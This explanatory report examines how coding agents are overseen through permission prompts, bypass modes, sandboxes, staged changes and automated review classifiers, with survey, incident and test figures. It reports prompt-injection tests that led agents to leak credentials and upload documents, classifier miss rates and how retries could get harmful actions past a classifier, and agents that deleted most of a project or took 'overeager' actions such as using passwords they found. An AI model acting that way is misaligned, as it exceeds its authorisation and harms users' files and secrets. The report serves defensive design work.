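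This calculation assumes that the number of requests causes the decline, which Anthropic's comparison doesn't prove. It also assumes that people catch serious and trivial harms at the same rate, and that the lower rate applies to every request. That last assumption is too pessimistic for a single session, because people still catch harms at the higher rate in the early requests. Suppose instead that people catch 17% of harms in the first 50 requests and 5% after that, and that the original and added requests arrive in random order.

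| Requests per session | Average catch rate | Harm the added requests must cover |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 11% | 0.55 × H |
| 200 | 8% | 1.1 × H |
| Any number, if the lower rate applies throughout | 5% | 2.4 × H |

In the example with 100 requests, people would prevent $13.20 in losses, still less than the original $17. If the ten important requests always came first, the extra ones would not reduce the attention people gave them within that session. But attention recovers only partly overnight, so someone who answers hundreds of requests a day may start the next morning below 17%.

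Two simulations reach similar conclusions. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) models a reviewer who tires, and protection rises and then falls as the system asks more often. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) models agents under attack and assumes that each prompt makes the next approval more likely. When the system asked only about amounts and new payees, attacks succeeded in 31% of sessions, mostly (25 percentage points) through actions the system no longer asked about. Removing requests therefore helps only if the remaining ones cover the actions that matter. Both models assume a rate at which people tire, and in the second, changing that rate changes the ranking of policies.

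### What users say they do, and what they want to see

Many users admit they don't read everything. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more. Of those surveyed, 107 answered the questions about permission requests, and they could choose more than one answer.

| What respondents said | Share |
|---|---|
| I read requests carefully | 47.7% |
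| I skim them | 33.6% |
| I check which file the request names | 31.8% |
| I look mainly at the command or title | 25.2% |
| I approve by default | 20.6% |
| I have become less careful over time | 33.6% |

One interviewee said that close reading defeats the purpose of a fast agent if "every 10 seconds I have to click something". Another worried about permissions at first but stopped caring once the requests became familiar. People also say they read some requests more carefully than others. About 77% say they do this for requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 64% for unexpected requests. If they do, the catch rate for the most dangerous requests should fall less than the break-even calculation assumes.

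These answers probably make the respondents look more careful than they are. The volunteers may have had unusually strong views about permissions, and Salerno and colleagues suspect that more than a third have really become less careful. In Yan's study, some participants said beforehand that the assistant should never take a certain action. Those who had written their own rules later approved 24 of the assistant's 56 requests to take the action they had ruled out.

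Users' confidence is also a poor guide to whether they have caught a problem. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people built small programs with a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code had a hidden defect that passed the automatic checks. Participants found and fixed 28 of 71 such defects. In 79% of the cases where they missed one, they rated their confidence that the program was correct at 4 or 5 out of 5. People who often delegated work to agents did no better than those who rarely did.

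A person who approves requests without reading them may still be supervising the agent in some other way. Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* and concluded that people also set limits in advance, plan with the agent and review the work afterwards. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 52% said they check the result once the agent has finished. Checking afterwards is sensible when the agent's actions are reversible, but it comes too late for irreversible ones.

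Even a careful user can judge only what the request shows. In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) found that most approval prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line. Technical users can sometimes interpret it, but others usually can't. Zhong and colleagues found 31 incident reports in which the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files. In one, a user approved "python3 setup.py", a routine way to install software, and so authorised whatever code the script contained.

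Of the respondents, 58% wanted a lasting record of what the agent did, 56% wanted finer control over permissions, and 46% wanted a clearer view of the files and other resources the agent had accessed. But 42% said they sometimes skip the agent's explanations of its reasoning because they are short of time, tired or faced with too much information, so a longer prompt could make matters worse. Salerno and colleagues recommend making the important parts easier to find. A prompt could state whether the action can be undone and how, so that deleting a file with a backup no longer looks the same as deleting the only copy.

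They also recommend that a system not treat repeated approvals as a lasting preference. Someone who has approved the same kind of command fifty times may want the agent to stop asking, or may just have been in a hurry.

### Measuring attention in one's own team

A deployer can copy the main idea of Anthropic's experiment by occasionally replacing a routine request with a dangerous-looking one that does nothing when approved. Choosing its position at random would avoid the uncertainty about long sessions. Including some requests that look unusual but are harmless would also help, by measuring false blocks. A small team will get an imprecise result. If people stop 14 of 100 test requests, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 8% to 22%. Sending more tests gives a better estimate, but it also makes suspicious requests less rare, which may change the behaviour the deployer is trying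 to measure.

Response times are easier to collect. Yan's participants took about eight seconds per prompt on average when they had to decide on every action. If half of a team's approvals take less than a second, people can't be reading anything but the shortest commands. Slow answers are harder to interpret because the person may have been doing something else. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, people spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they didn't, but some of the extra time must have gone into the repair.

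These tests are better at measuring inattention than curing it. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, researchers tried seven ways to help people find rare targets, and only one worked. That method, short bursts in which targets were common and people learned whether they had been right, also caused more false alarms. In *Looks Fine to Me*, participants caught 12 of 24 hidden defects in tasks right after an obvious failure by the agent, but only one of 11 when one trouble-free task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so it is weak evidence, but it suggests that such a failure may keep people alert for no longer than a task or two.

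## Judging whether the costs lead people to switch caution off

Some users who tire of confirmation requests turn them off instead of clicking through them. If costly precautions regularly have this effect, a strict policy can leave a deployer with less protection than a mild one. Zhong and colleagues believe that they do, and write that excessive, uninformative prompts "drive users to always allow". The argument needs five claims to be true:

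1. Precautions take effort.
2. The people who run agents notice the effort.
3. They switch precautions off because of it.
4. They switch off more than the part that bothered them.
5. More harm follows than a milder precaution would have allowed.

There is little doubt that answering requests takes effort and that people notice it. But people who dislike frequent requests may still want some. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 22.4% refused to give blanket permission and preferred to answer each time. One group in Yan's experiment set its own rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each rule. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, but they did so before the simulated day began, when they had not yet answered a long run of requests.

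### What Claude Code users had switched off by June 2026

Anthropic published three figures about Claude Code. They concern shell commands, which are typed instructions that can do almost anything on a computer.

| Measure | Share | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| Started in bypass mode | 25% | Interactive sessions |
| Had used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command | 62% | Users |
| Had written a rule that allows certain shell commands without asking | 49.5% | Active command-line users |

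The 25% is a share of sessions, so heavy users count for more, and the share of people who work this way could be much smaller. The 62% counts someone who once silenced requests about a harmless command the same as someone who never sees a request. Neither figure measures people's reasons.

The allow-rules are good evidence that people switch off more than the part that bothers them. According to Anthropic, 5% allow every shell command, and another 43% allow an interpreter such as Python, a program that runs whatever code it receives. A user who is tired of approving test runs might allow every command that starts with "python". The agent can then delete files through Python without asking, so Anthropic considers such a rule nearly equivalent to allowing everything. It is unclear from the article whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all active users or only of those who wrote a rule, so the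 total with very broad rules is either 48% of users or about 24%.

Product design explains some of this breadth. In an example from Zhong and colleagues, Codex asks to change one word in one file, and the user can either approve that change once or tell Codex to stop asking about "sed -i", a command that can edit any file. Bypass mode is broader still. According to Anthropic's documentation, it skips requests even for changes to protected folders, including the one that holds a project's version history. Someone who turns it on to run a batch of tests also lets the agent change the history they might need for a rollback.

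### What 290 incident reports can show

Before designing the YoloFS file system, Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files, from February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 205 came from GitHub, 31 from social media, 25 from product forums, 18 from blogs and 11 from the National Vulnerability Database, a list of security flaws. The reports cover 13 products, and 97 concern Claude Code.

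The team removed duplicates and cases where the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action. They labelled 100 reports by hand, had an agent label all 290, and then reviewed the agent's labels. They classed 158 reports as confirmed harm, 49 as attack demonstrations, and 83 as weaknesses that nobody had shown to cause harm.

Automatic approval contributed to 80 reports (28%). Forty-one reports, some of which may be among those 80, involved a sandbox that didn't suit the work. Some blocked legitimate tasks, such as running tests or building a program, while others left important files exposed. When a sandbox blocks a command, many products offer to run it again outside the sandbox. Zhong and colleagues argue that repeated offers push users to turn the sandbox off entirely.

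In one report, a user of Cursor, another coding agent, turned off its delete protection because it was stopping the agent from clearing out duplicate files. This also left every other file unprotected, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

The case shows that this can happen, but not how often. Calculating a rate would require the number of sessions with and without automatic approval, and nobody knows either number for these products and dates. People are also more likely to report a dramatic loss than a small one, and a user who stops a bad command at the prompt usually has nothing to report.

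It is tempting to compare the 28% of reports with the 25% of Claude Code sessions that started in bypass mode, and to conclude that automatic approval adds almost no risk. But the second figure covers one product in June 2026, after the last report. The answer changes completely with the assumed share of sessions that ran with automatic approval while the reports accumulated:

| Assumed share of sessions with automatic approval | Reports per session, relative to other sessions |
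|---|---|
| 10% | 3.4 times as many |
| 25% | 1.1 times as many |
| 50% | 0.4 times as many |

Even these ratios assume that users in both groups were equally likely to publish a report.

### Other reasons to turn requests off

A user may turn off approval requests because the agent has earned some trust. In its February 2026 study of agent autonomy, Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for people with about 750 sessions. Either growing annoyance or growing confidence could explain the rise. Among Anthropic's staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session.

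The comparison also includes only people who signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by publication had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have wanted more automation from the start. Anthropic also points out that manual approval was the default, so some of the rise may come from people gradually setting up the product as they like it.

Other users do work where mistakes matter little. Anthropic had a model classify nearly a million tool calls by agents its customers had built, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. But agents make many calls, and at GitHub Copilot's average of 43.6 per session, that rate would mean about one irreversible action every three sessions. This is only a rough estimate because the two figures come from different products.

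Isolation is a third reason. In its documentation, Anthropic tells people to use bypass mode only in a container or virtual machine, where the agent can't damage anything outside. Such a session may be safer than one with permission requests on an ordinary laptop. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 82.2% said they were more likely to grant permission in an isolated environment. Anthropic's 25% doesn't separate isolated sessions from others, so some of those users may be following the instructions. Even in an isolated session, though, an agent can leak any password the user has shared with the container.

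Users may also have moved from approving actions to watching the agent. Anthropic found that new users interrupted 5% of turns (a turn is a stretch of work that ends when the agent stops) and experienced users about 9%, which it interprets as a change in how people supervise. But a person who no longer sees approval requests can stop the agent only by interrupting it, so interruptions could rise even if people watched no more closely. Of the interruptions, 32% supplied missing context or a correction, and 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

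Watching also works badly for fast, irreversible actions, since a file may be gone before anyone can react. Some people who stop approving actions don't start watching the agent either. Although 69.2% of survey respondents said they interrupt or redirect agents, 40.2% said they let agents run with little monitoring. One interviewee described his method as "just hope it does the right thing".

A person can have several of these reasons and also be annoyed, but the remedy depends on the reason. Reducing the number of requests might persuade people who switched caution off because of the interruptions to turn it back on. It would do little for someone who works in a disposable container and has nothing to protect.

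### How much protection people lose

Turning off requests removes only the protection they provided, so a deployer loses most when careful people turn them off. Anthropic's paid testers stopped only 13.6% of dangerous commands, so turning requests off would have let through about 16% more. The people in Yan's experiment who answered every request blocked 59.6% of the actions that went too far, so turning requests off would have let through about 2.5 times as many.

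In Yan's group with self-written rules, the assistant carried out 148 actions that went beyond the user's request. Participants approved 133 of them at the time, and only 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule. This split depends on how rarely people chose "allow", but it shows that harm can occur even while a precaution is still on.

Anthropic also examined real Claude Code sessions that its safety system had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with automated review. The comparison doesn't cover bypass mode or any sessions that the system didn't flag.

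A test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs did include agents with no checks. The testers hid malicious instructions in material the agents would read, and tried each of 72 scenarios ten times. Removing automated review made almost no difference for the latest Claude models. Attacks on them succeeded 0.09% of the time in bypass mode and never with review. The difference was large for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, where the success rate rose from 5.83% with automated review to 19.03% with full access.

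These were deliberate attacks, not an agent's own mistakes, and no person was answering requests, so there is little evidence for the last claim in the argument. Testing it would require comparing bypass mode with requests that people actually answer, on similar work, and neither of Anthropic's comparisons does this.

### Machine guards, Windows prompts and lane warnings

Factories have dealt with the same problem for decades, because workers sometimes disable the guards and sensors that keep them away from moving machine parts. DGUV's *Bypassing of protective devices on machinery* describes a study that the German accident insurers completed in 2006. Almost 1,000 safety experts estimated that workers bypassed about a third of all safety devices, at least temporarily. Many devices slowed the work considerably, and many of the workers who bypassed them faced no consequences.

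A later survey, DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards*, ran from 2020 to 2022 and had 839 respondents, mostly safety professionals. On average, they estimated that workers had disabled safeguards on 27.2% of machines. The two results don't establish a decline, because the earlier one is for devices and the later one is for machines.

The later survey supports the link between cost and disabling. Respondents most often named troubleshooting as the task for which people disable safeguards (63.3%), followed by setting up a machine (52.1%) and repairing it (51.1%). In all these tasks, a worker may need to see the machine moving up close. The type of safeguard also mattered:

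| Safeguard | Respondents who said people disable it often or permanently |
|---|---|
| Movable guards, such as a door that stops the machine when opened | 45.4% |
| Fixed guards, such as a fence | 32.1% |
| Protective devices, such as a light barrier that stops the machine when someone reaches through | 14.9% |

DGUV's explanation is that light barriers and similar devices get in the way less. They may also be harder to defeat than a door switch, which a worker can bypass with a spare part.

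According to the survey, people also switch off safeguards more than they need to. The 27.2% of machines with disabled safeguards consists of 17.2% where workers disabled them only for certain tasks and then restored them, and 10% where they stayed off whether or not the task required it. More than a third of these machines were therefore unprotected even during work that the safeguards didn't hinder, and the next person to use one might not know. All these figures are estimates by people who chose to answer a survey about safety, so they are less reliable than inspections would be.

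Windows Vista is a counterexample. In 2007, it began asking for approval before programs made changes to the system, a feature called User Account Control. Microsoft's *What Percentage of Consumers Have UAC Enabled on Windows Vista?* (2008) checked 9 million sessions from late 2007 and found the feature still on in 88% of consumer sessions, up from 84%. By contrast, a computer magazine's editor wrote that most users turned it off within moments.

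Loud complaints are therefore poor evidence that most people have switched something off. But Vista prompted people far less often than an agent does. *User Account Control*, a 2008 article by Microsoft vice president Fathi, reports at least one prompt in 50% of sessions at first and in 33% later. Fathi also admits that the off switch was hard to find. People who kept the feature on did not necessarily use it well. They approved 89% of prompts at first and 91% later, and in one laboratory study only 13% of people could say specifically why they had seen a prompt.

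The Windows figures also show how easily cause and effect can be confused. Computerworld's *Users turning off UAC put their PCs at risk, says Microsoft* reports that on one day, nearly 23% of the PCs that Microsoft found infected with certain dangerous programs had UAC turned off, about twice the 12% of sessions without it in 2007. Several of these programs turned UAC off themselves after getting in, so in some cases the infection came first, and the higher rate doesn't by itself show that turning UAC off was dangerous.

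Cars provide the clearest example of people returning to a precaution. In two studies, both reported in Wakeman (2025), researchers for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research group, checked which safety systems were on in cars at dealerships. Automatic braking was on in 93% of vehicles each time. Systems that react when a car drifts out of its lane were on in only 51% of vehicles in the earlier study, but in 87% in the later one.

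Manufacturers had redesigned the lane systems in the meantime. AASHTO Journal's *IIHS Study* quotes a description of the new designs as "a little harder to turn off and a lot less annoying". Because both things changed, we can't tell how much of the rise came from the lower annoyance. Carrier Management (2024) notes that drivers were more likely to leave a system on if turning it off required a settings menu rather than a button.

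The cars also show that people don't always go straight from full protection to none. Among vehicles that could steer themselves back into the lane, 76% had steering correction on, and 11%, almost half of the rest, had only the warning. Some of the warning-only cars may have come from the factory that way, but drivers can choose a middle setting only if the manufacturer provides one.

### When an organisation controls the setting

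A person working alone can turn on bypass mode whenever the requests become annoying, but a company can prevent its employees from doing so. GitHub's *Enterprise-managed settings now support bypass permission controls* (2026) announced a setting that lets administrators block automatic approval in two of its coding tools, and Claude Code has a similar one. Employees who can't use bypass mode can still write very broad allow-rules, so Anthropic's instructions for administrators include a second setting that makes Claude Code ignore any permission rules users have written.

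The argument that costs lead people to switch caution off is much weaker for a company that uses both settings. But the costs remain, and employees who would have turned requests off may instead approve them without reading them, or use a different agent that the company doesn't control.

*Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes the case of Nuro, a self-driving technology company. Its engineers hated answering permission requests, but the company considered it too dangerous to let them skip permissions. One engineer started building a tool in which a small model approved routine actions, about 90% of the total, and sent the sensitive ones to a person. He dropped the project when Anthropic released automated review. In this case, the burden of answering requests led to a search for a precaution that took less effort. The account comes from Anthropic, which chose which customers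 to feature.

Vorwerck also describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who wanted the speed of bypass mode but thought it left him too exposed. He uses automated review for most work and checks each tool call by hand when the agent has access to live systems. Experienced people may therefore adjust their caution to the stakes, and a company-wide lock could prevent them from doing so.

Management's attitude may matter as much as the lock. In DGUV's later survey, workers had disabled safeguards on 33% of machines in companies where managers tolerated it, and on 22.9% where they didn't. In the tolerant companies, 36.8% of respondents knew of an accident that had resulted, compared with 17.9% in the others. But tolerant companies may also be careless in other ways, and small companies were more tolerant and more likely to have machines with disabled safeguards. The gap therefore probably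 overstates what a manager could achieve just by forbidding the practice.

### How a milder setting can protect more

A simple model makes the trade-off explicit. Let a be the share of work for which people keep a setting on, and h the share of harm that it prevents when it is on. Then

protection = a × h

Suppose, with invented figures, that a strict setting asks for approval before every change and prevents 40% of harm while on, but people keep it on for only half their work. A mild setting asks only before irreversible actions and prevents 30% of harm while on, and people keep it on for 90% of their work. A third option is to lock the strict setting on, but the people who wanted to turn it off then approve almost everything, so it prevents only 10% of harm in that half of the work.

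| Policy | Kept on | Harm prevented when on | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 50% | 40% | 20% |
| Mild | 90% | 30% | 27% |
| Strict and locked | 100% | 25% on average | 25% |

The mild setting prevents the most harm overall, although it prevents less than the strict setting when both are on. It would match the strict setting's 20% even if it prevented only about 22% of harm when on, since 0.9 × 22% is about 20%. The lane systems provide real values for a, since drivers leave one design on in 87% of cars and another in 51%. At those rates, the more popular design protects as much overall even if it is only 59% as effective when on.

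The result can reverse if people turn the setting off mainly where it is safe. Suppose the half of the work done without the strict setting runs in containers and carries a tenth of the risk of the other half. The strict setting then covers 91% of the total risk and prevents 36% of the harm. If the 10% of work done without the mild setting also runs in containers, the mild setting covers 98% of the risk but prevents only 29% of the harm. A deployer should therefore measure a as a share of risk, not of sessions.

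The model also assumes that people who leave a setting have no protection at all. If they have some, so that a share f of harm is still prevented, the formula becomes

protection = a × h + (1 − a) × f

Suppose people who turn requests off get automated review instead, and this review prevents 25% of harm. Protection under the strict policy rises from 20% to 32.5%, and under the mild policy from 27% to 29.5%. The strict policy is now better because people who turn its requests off still get some protection. A deployer who can't make requests less annoying may do better to improve the protection people have after turning them off.

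For Claude Code, the model suggests that bypass mode may not be the largest problem. If 25% of sessions run without requests and the risk is the same in every session, restoring requests in all of them would raise protection by at most a third, because *a* would rise from 0.75 to 1. Doubling the catch rate from 13.6% to 27.2% would double protection. Broad allow-rules make *a* smaller than 0.75, but Anthropic's figures don't show by how much.

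### An experiment that would test the cause

A vendor could test whether the effort of answering requests makes people switch precautions off by randomly assigning new users to two versions of the same agent. One version would ask before every change. The other would also ask before reading ordinary project files, which adds many requests but very little protection. If more people in the second group turned requests off, the extra effort would be the cause, since random assignment would make trust, type of work and use of containers similar in both groups.

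The experiment should also vary how hard it is to turn requests off, by giving half of each group a button and the other half a settings menu. That would separate the two changes that car manufacturers made together. The vendor would record whether people turned off only the requests about reading or all of them, to test whether they turn off more than the requests that bother them.

To measure harm, the vendor could have every agent work on a staged copy of the files and count the harmful changes in it. It would have to compare everyone in one group with everyone in the other, including those who had turned requests off, because comparing only the people who kept them on would bring back self-selection.

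By the usual statistical standards, an experiment would need about 1,100 people per group to detect a difference between 20% and 25% of users turning requests off. Harm is much rarer, so measuring it would take a larger experiment. If one user in 1,000 suffered a serious loss in one group and one in 2,000 in the other, detecting the difference would take about 47,000 people per group, and only a large vendor could run an experiment of that size.

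A change Anthropic made allows a weaker test. On August 14, 2026, it began making automated review the default for new sessions on its individual and Team plans, while Enterprise customers still had to choose it. If the use of bypass mode then fell faster on the individual and Team plans than on Enterprise, that would suggest people had been using it to avoid the effort rather than the protection. Because the customers on these plans differ in other ways, and many Enterprise administrators may have already blocked bypass mode, each group's change would have to be measured against its own earlier trend.

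## Choosing cheaper ways to keep the protection

A deployer can reduce confirmation requests without turning them all off. In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian compared 59 papers, 21 products and 26 plugins available by April 2026 and concluded that every existing mechanism either requires many human decisions or gives weak security. The designs below are still worth trying, in the order listed. Staging and sandboxes apply fixed rules that make many requests unnecessary, so fewer actions depend on the judgement of a tired person or a second model.

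### Stage the changes and review them once

With staging, the user doesn't have to guess in advance what each command will do, because they can review what all the commands did at the end. Zhong and colleagues measured how many interruptions this saves on 112 routine tasks, each a single operation such as copying or deleting a file. They ran Claude Code with and without their YoloFS file system, and also tested other agents, including Codex. The table shows the average number of times a task stopped to wait for the user's response.

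| Location of the file | Claude Code with YoloFS | Claude Code alone | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the project | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Outside the project | 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Reached through a link | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| All tasks | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.4 |

Claude Code succeeded at 99% of the tasks with YoloFS and 98% without it. Most of the reduction in prompts came from work inside the project, where prompts were unnecessary because the user could still reject the changes.

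These averages exclude the final review. A user who commits after every operation would respond 1.4 times per operation with YoloFS, compared with 0.9 with Claude Code alone. But one review can cover many operations, so over n operations the user would respond 0.4n + 1 times with YoloFS and 0.9n times with Claude Code alone. The two are equal at n = 2. With twenty operations, YoloFS would prompt the user eight times before the review and Claude Code alone would prompt them eighteen times, so the review could take as long as ten prompts before staging took more of the user's time. At the eight seconds per prompt in Yan's experiment, that is 80 seconds. This estimate is rough because each test started afresh. In a long session, users can tell either system to stop prompting them about something, which would lower both counts.

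Staging also lets the agent catch its own mistakes. In the 11 tasks with hidden damage, Claude Code with YoloFS undid the damage eight times without being told to look for it. Without YoloFS, it let the damage happen in ten tasks and asked the user in the other. In one of the eight, a script for tidying up code deleted two documents and rewrote two source files. The agent investigated, rolled back, and only then read the script and recognised it as destructive.

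In the other three tasks, the damage looked like part of the job. One script copied the source code to a new folder and then deleted the original. The agent noticed the deletion but took it for a normal step in releasing software. The damage left for the user's final review is therefore likely to be the hardest to recognise, so deletions and overwritten settings should come first in the list. The test projects had only 10 to 41 lines of code, and an agent or a person would find it harder to spot two missing files among a thousand changes.

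YoloFS still has to prompt the user about sensitive files. If nobody answers in time, it denies access and lets the agent continue. The user's answer can become a lasting rule for a file or folder, which applies whichever command the agent uses to reach it. Such a rule is much safer than one that allows every Python command, because it gives access only to the file or folder the user named.

### Let a sandbox approve routine work

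With a sandbox, the deployer decides in advance which folders the agent may change and which servers it may contact. The operating system enforces these limits, and the agent needs no approval for anything within them. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes Claude Code's sandbox, in which commands can change files only in the working folder and all internet traffic goes through a program that prompts the user about unfamiliar servers. The limits also apply to any program that a command starts, so a script can't delete files outside the working folder either.

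Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that the sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84%. At that rate, a session with 50 prompts would drop to eight. Anthropic doesn't explain how it made the comparison. A deployer whose agent often needs the internet or other folders would probably see a smaller reduction.

Fewer prompts don't necessarily mean less harm, because changes inside the working folder take effect at once and the agent can still delete the whole project without asking. A snapshot taken at the start of the session and stored where the agent can't reach it would cover most of that risk.

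Commands that can't run inside the sandbox take extra work, because Codex has to ask the user and run them again outside it. In Zhong and colleagues' routine tasks, Codex averaged 1.8 tool calls per task (1.4 inside the project and 2.1 outside it), compared with 1.0 for Claude Code alone. Once the user approves the second attempt, the sandbox no longer protects against that command. In all 11 tasks with hidden damage, Codex asked to run the command outside the sandbox, and its request showed the command but not the damage.

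A deployer can reduce these reruns by adjusting the limits. OpenAI's *Auto-review*, part of the Codex documentation, recommends adding the folders the agent needs and allowing exact commands, such as the one that runs a project's tests. It warns against allowing every command that starts with "python". Someone has to update these settings as the work changes.

Data can still leave a sandbox by a permitted route. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, could contact only approved servers, including Anthropic's own. An outside researcher showed that a malicious file could make the agent upload a user's documents to an attacker's account on Anthropic's server. Anthropic has since blocked the use of other people's account keys.

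A sandbox can stop leaks that other checks would miss. In an exercise at Anthropic, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code instructions that included sending the employee's cloud credentials to an outside server. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 attempts. A reviewer that looks for departures from the user's instructions would have found none, because the instruction came from the user. Anthropic concluded that only limits on network and file access could have prevented the leak.

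Claude Cowork originally ran entirely inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system, because its typical user can't judge a shell command. A virtual machine isolates the agent more strongly, but it takes longer to start and prevents a company's security software from monitoring the agent. Some of Anthropic's corporate customers objected to the lack of monitoring.

### Approve a plan instead of each step

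Some tasks can't stay inside a sandbox, but the user can still make one decision instead of many. The agent writes a plan, the user edits and accepts it, and the agent carries it out. *Magentic-UI* (2025) describes a system that doesn't act until the user accepts the plan. The user's effort comes at the start, while they are already thinking about the task, and the agent doesn't sit idle halfway through. *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways* (2026) notes that Claude Code, VS Code and Cursor all have a plan mode. Claude Code users reject plans far more often than single requests.

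A plan takes effort to get right. The developers whom Dhanorkar and Passi interviewed often revised their plans several times, and some found that a vague plan led the agent to misread the goal or overlook a constraint.

A good plan doesn't guarantee a good result. *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025) found that the agent failed 235 (33%) of the 717 tasks whose plans had received the highest quality rating. In 49% of these failures, it chose the right kind of action but got a detail wrong. In another 49%, it failed to produce a valid action at some step, and in 3% it chose the wrong action. Current models would probably fail less often than those of early 2025. An invalid action will often do nothing, but a wrong detail can send a payment to the wrong account, and a user who approves a plan to "pay the supplier" hasn't checked the account number.

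A plan should therefore list each irreversible step with its exact details, and the agent should ask again if any detail changes. Some products let people correct an action as well as accept or refuse it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes a feature of Amazon's agent platform that hands an action to a person, who can change its details before it runs. The system in *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways* lets users run part of a plan and check the result before continuing, which brings back some interruptions but limits how far a mistake can spread.

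Users can also approve whole categories of action by writing rules in advance. In Yan's experiment, this reduced the average number of prompts from 18.0 to 10.9. But people with rules blocked only about 40% of the actions that went beyond the request, compared with 59.6% for those who answered every prompt. Writing the rules also took time, and total time was not reliably lower. Most of the rules were set to "ask", so participants still had to make those decisions themselves. A plan may work better because it concerns a specific task, but no study has directly compared plans with rules.

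### Let a second model check what remains

Anthropic calls its version of automated review auto mode. It handles each tool call in one of three ways:

1. Tools that only read run at once, as do commands that the user has allowed with a narrow rule.
2. Edits inside the project folder also run at once, because the user can review them in the version history.
3. Everything else, including most shell commands and web requests, goes to a classifier, a model that decides whether to allow the action.

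Auto mode ignores very broad allow-rules, such as a rule that allows all Python commands. A user who wrote such a rule to avoid prompts therefore regains some protection by switching to auto mode.

The classifier works in two stages. The first makes a quick yes-or-no decision and errs towards blocking. If it would block the action, the second stage considers the same information, reasoning step by step, and makes the final decision. Most actions pass the first stage, so the slower reasoning is rarely needed.

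Anthropic tested the classifier on its employees' real tool calls, on real cases of "overeager" behaviour, and on artificial attempts to leak data. An overeager action serves the user's goal but goes beyond what the user authorised, such as using a password the agent happened to find.

| Test | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real tool calls) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
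| Overeager actions missed (52 real cases) | 6.6% | 17% |
| Data leaks missed (1,000 artificial cases) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most false blocks but lets more harmful actions through. Suppose one tool call in 1,000 is overeager. In about 10,000 calls, the second stage then prevents roughly 810 false blocks and lets one more overeager action through. That is worthwhile unless the missed action does more damage than about 780 false blocks. If a false block wastes ten cents of time and computing, the limit is $78 of damage, which an agent with access to a company's live database could easily exceed.

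The 17% figure represents about nine missed actions out of 52, and with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The cases came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so they don't include overeager actions that nobody noticed.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. For example, if a user asked the agent to "clean up" a set of code changes, the classifier might treat this as permission to overwrite the shared version history. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions, but every change did more harm than good. Anthropic considers the 17% miss rate a large improvement for someone who would otherwise use bypass mode, but arguably a step back for someone who reads every request carefully.

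### What happens after a block

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer method without working around the block. The agent stops and asks the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. If no user is present, the program ends.

This means most false blocks lead to one retry instead of a forty-minute wait. At GitHub Copilot's average of 43.6 tool calls per session, a rate of 0.4% would mean about one false block every six sessions. According to Anthropic, about 10% of sessions at Gusto included at least one block, whether justified or not.

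Retrying also gives a determined agent more chances to get a harmful action past the classifier. The agent can try three times before it reaches the limit of three blocks in a row. If the classifier missed 17% of harmful attempts and each attempt were independent, at least one of the three would get through 43% of the time. The real figure should be lower, because the classifier would probably judge similar attempts alike and most agents would follow the instruction to change course.

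Automated review also uses some computing power. Anthropic expected it to have a small effect on speed and cost (*Auto mode for Claude Code*, 2026). The company stopped charging individual and Team customers for the classifier in August.

Staging can make a block even safer. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes a system that combines the two by rolling back any command its automated approver blocks and telling the agent why.

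### OpenAI's version

OpenAI added automated review to Codex in April 2026. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates its use inside the company with 10,000 actions. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no review. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. After four of the refusals the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user. Manual approval would have stopped it 720 times, or 240 times as often, which fits OpenAI's summary of "roughly 200x".

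Because of the sandbox, the reviewer did not have to judge most of the 10,000 actions. Anthropic likewise describes auto mode as one layer of protection inside a sandbox, not a replacement for one.

| | Anthropic's auto mode | OpenAI's Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| What the reviewer reads | The user's messages and the agent's tool calls | Also the agent's visible messages and the tools' output |
| Blocks on ordinary work | 0.4% of harmless tool calls | 0.9% of requests to leave the sandbox |
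| Overeager actions missed | 17% of 52 real cases | 9.7% of artificial cases |
| When the agent has to stop | 3 blocks in a row, or 20 in a session | 3 blocks in a row, or 10 in the last 50 reviews |

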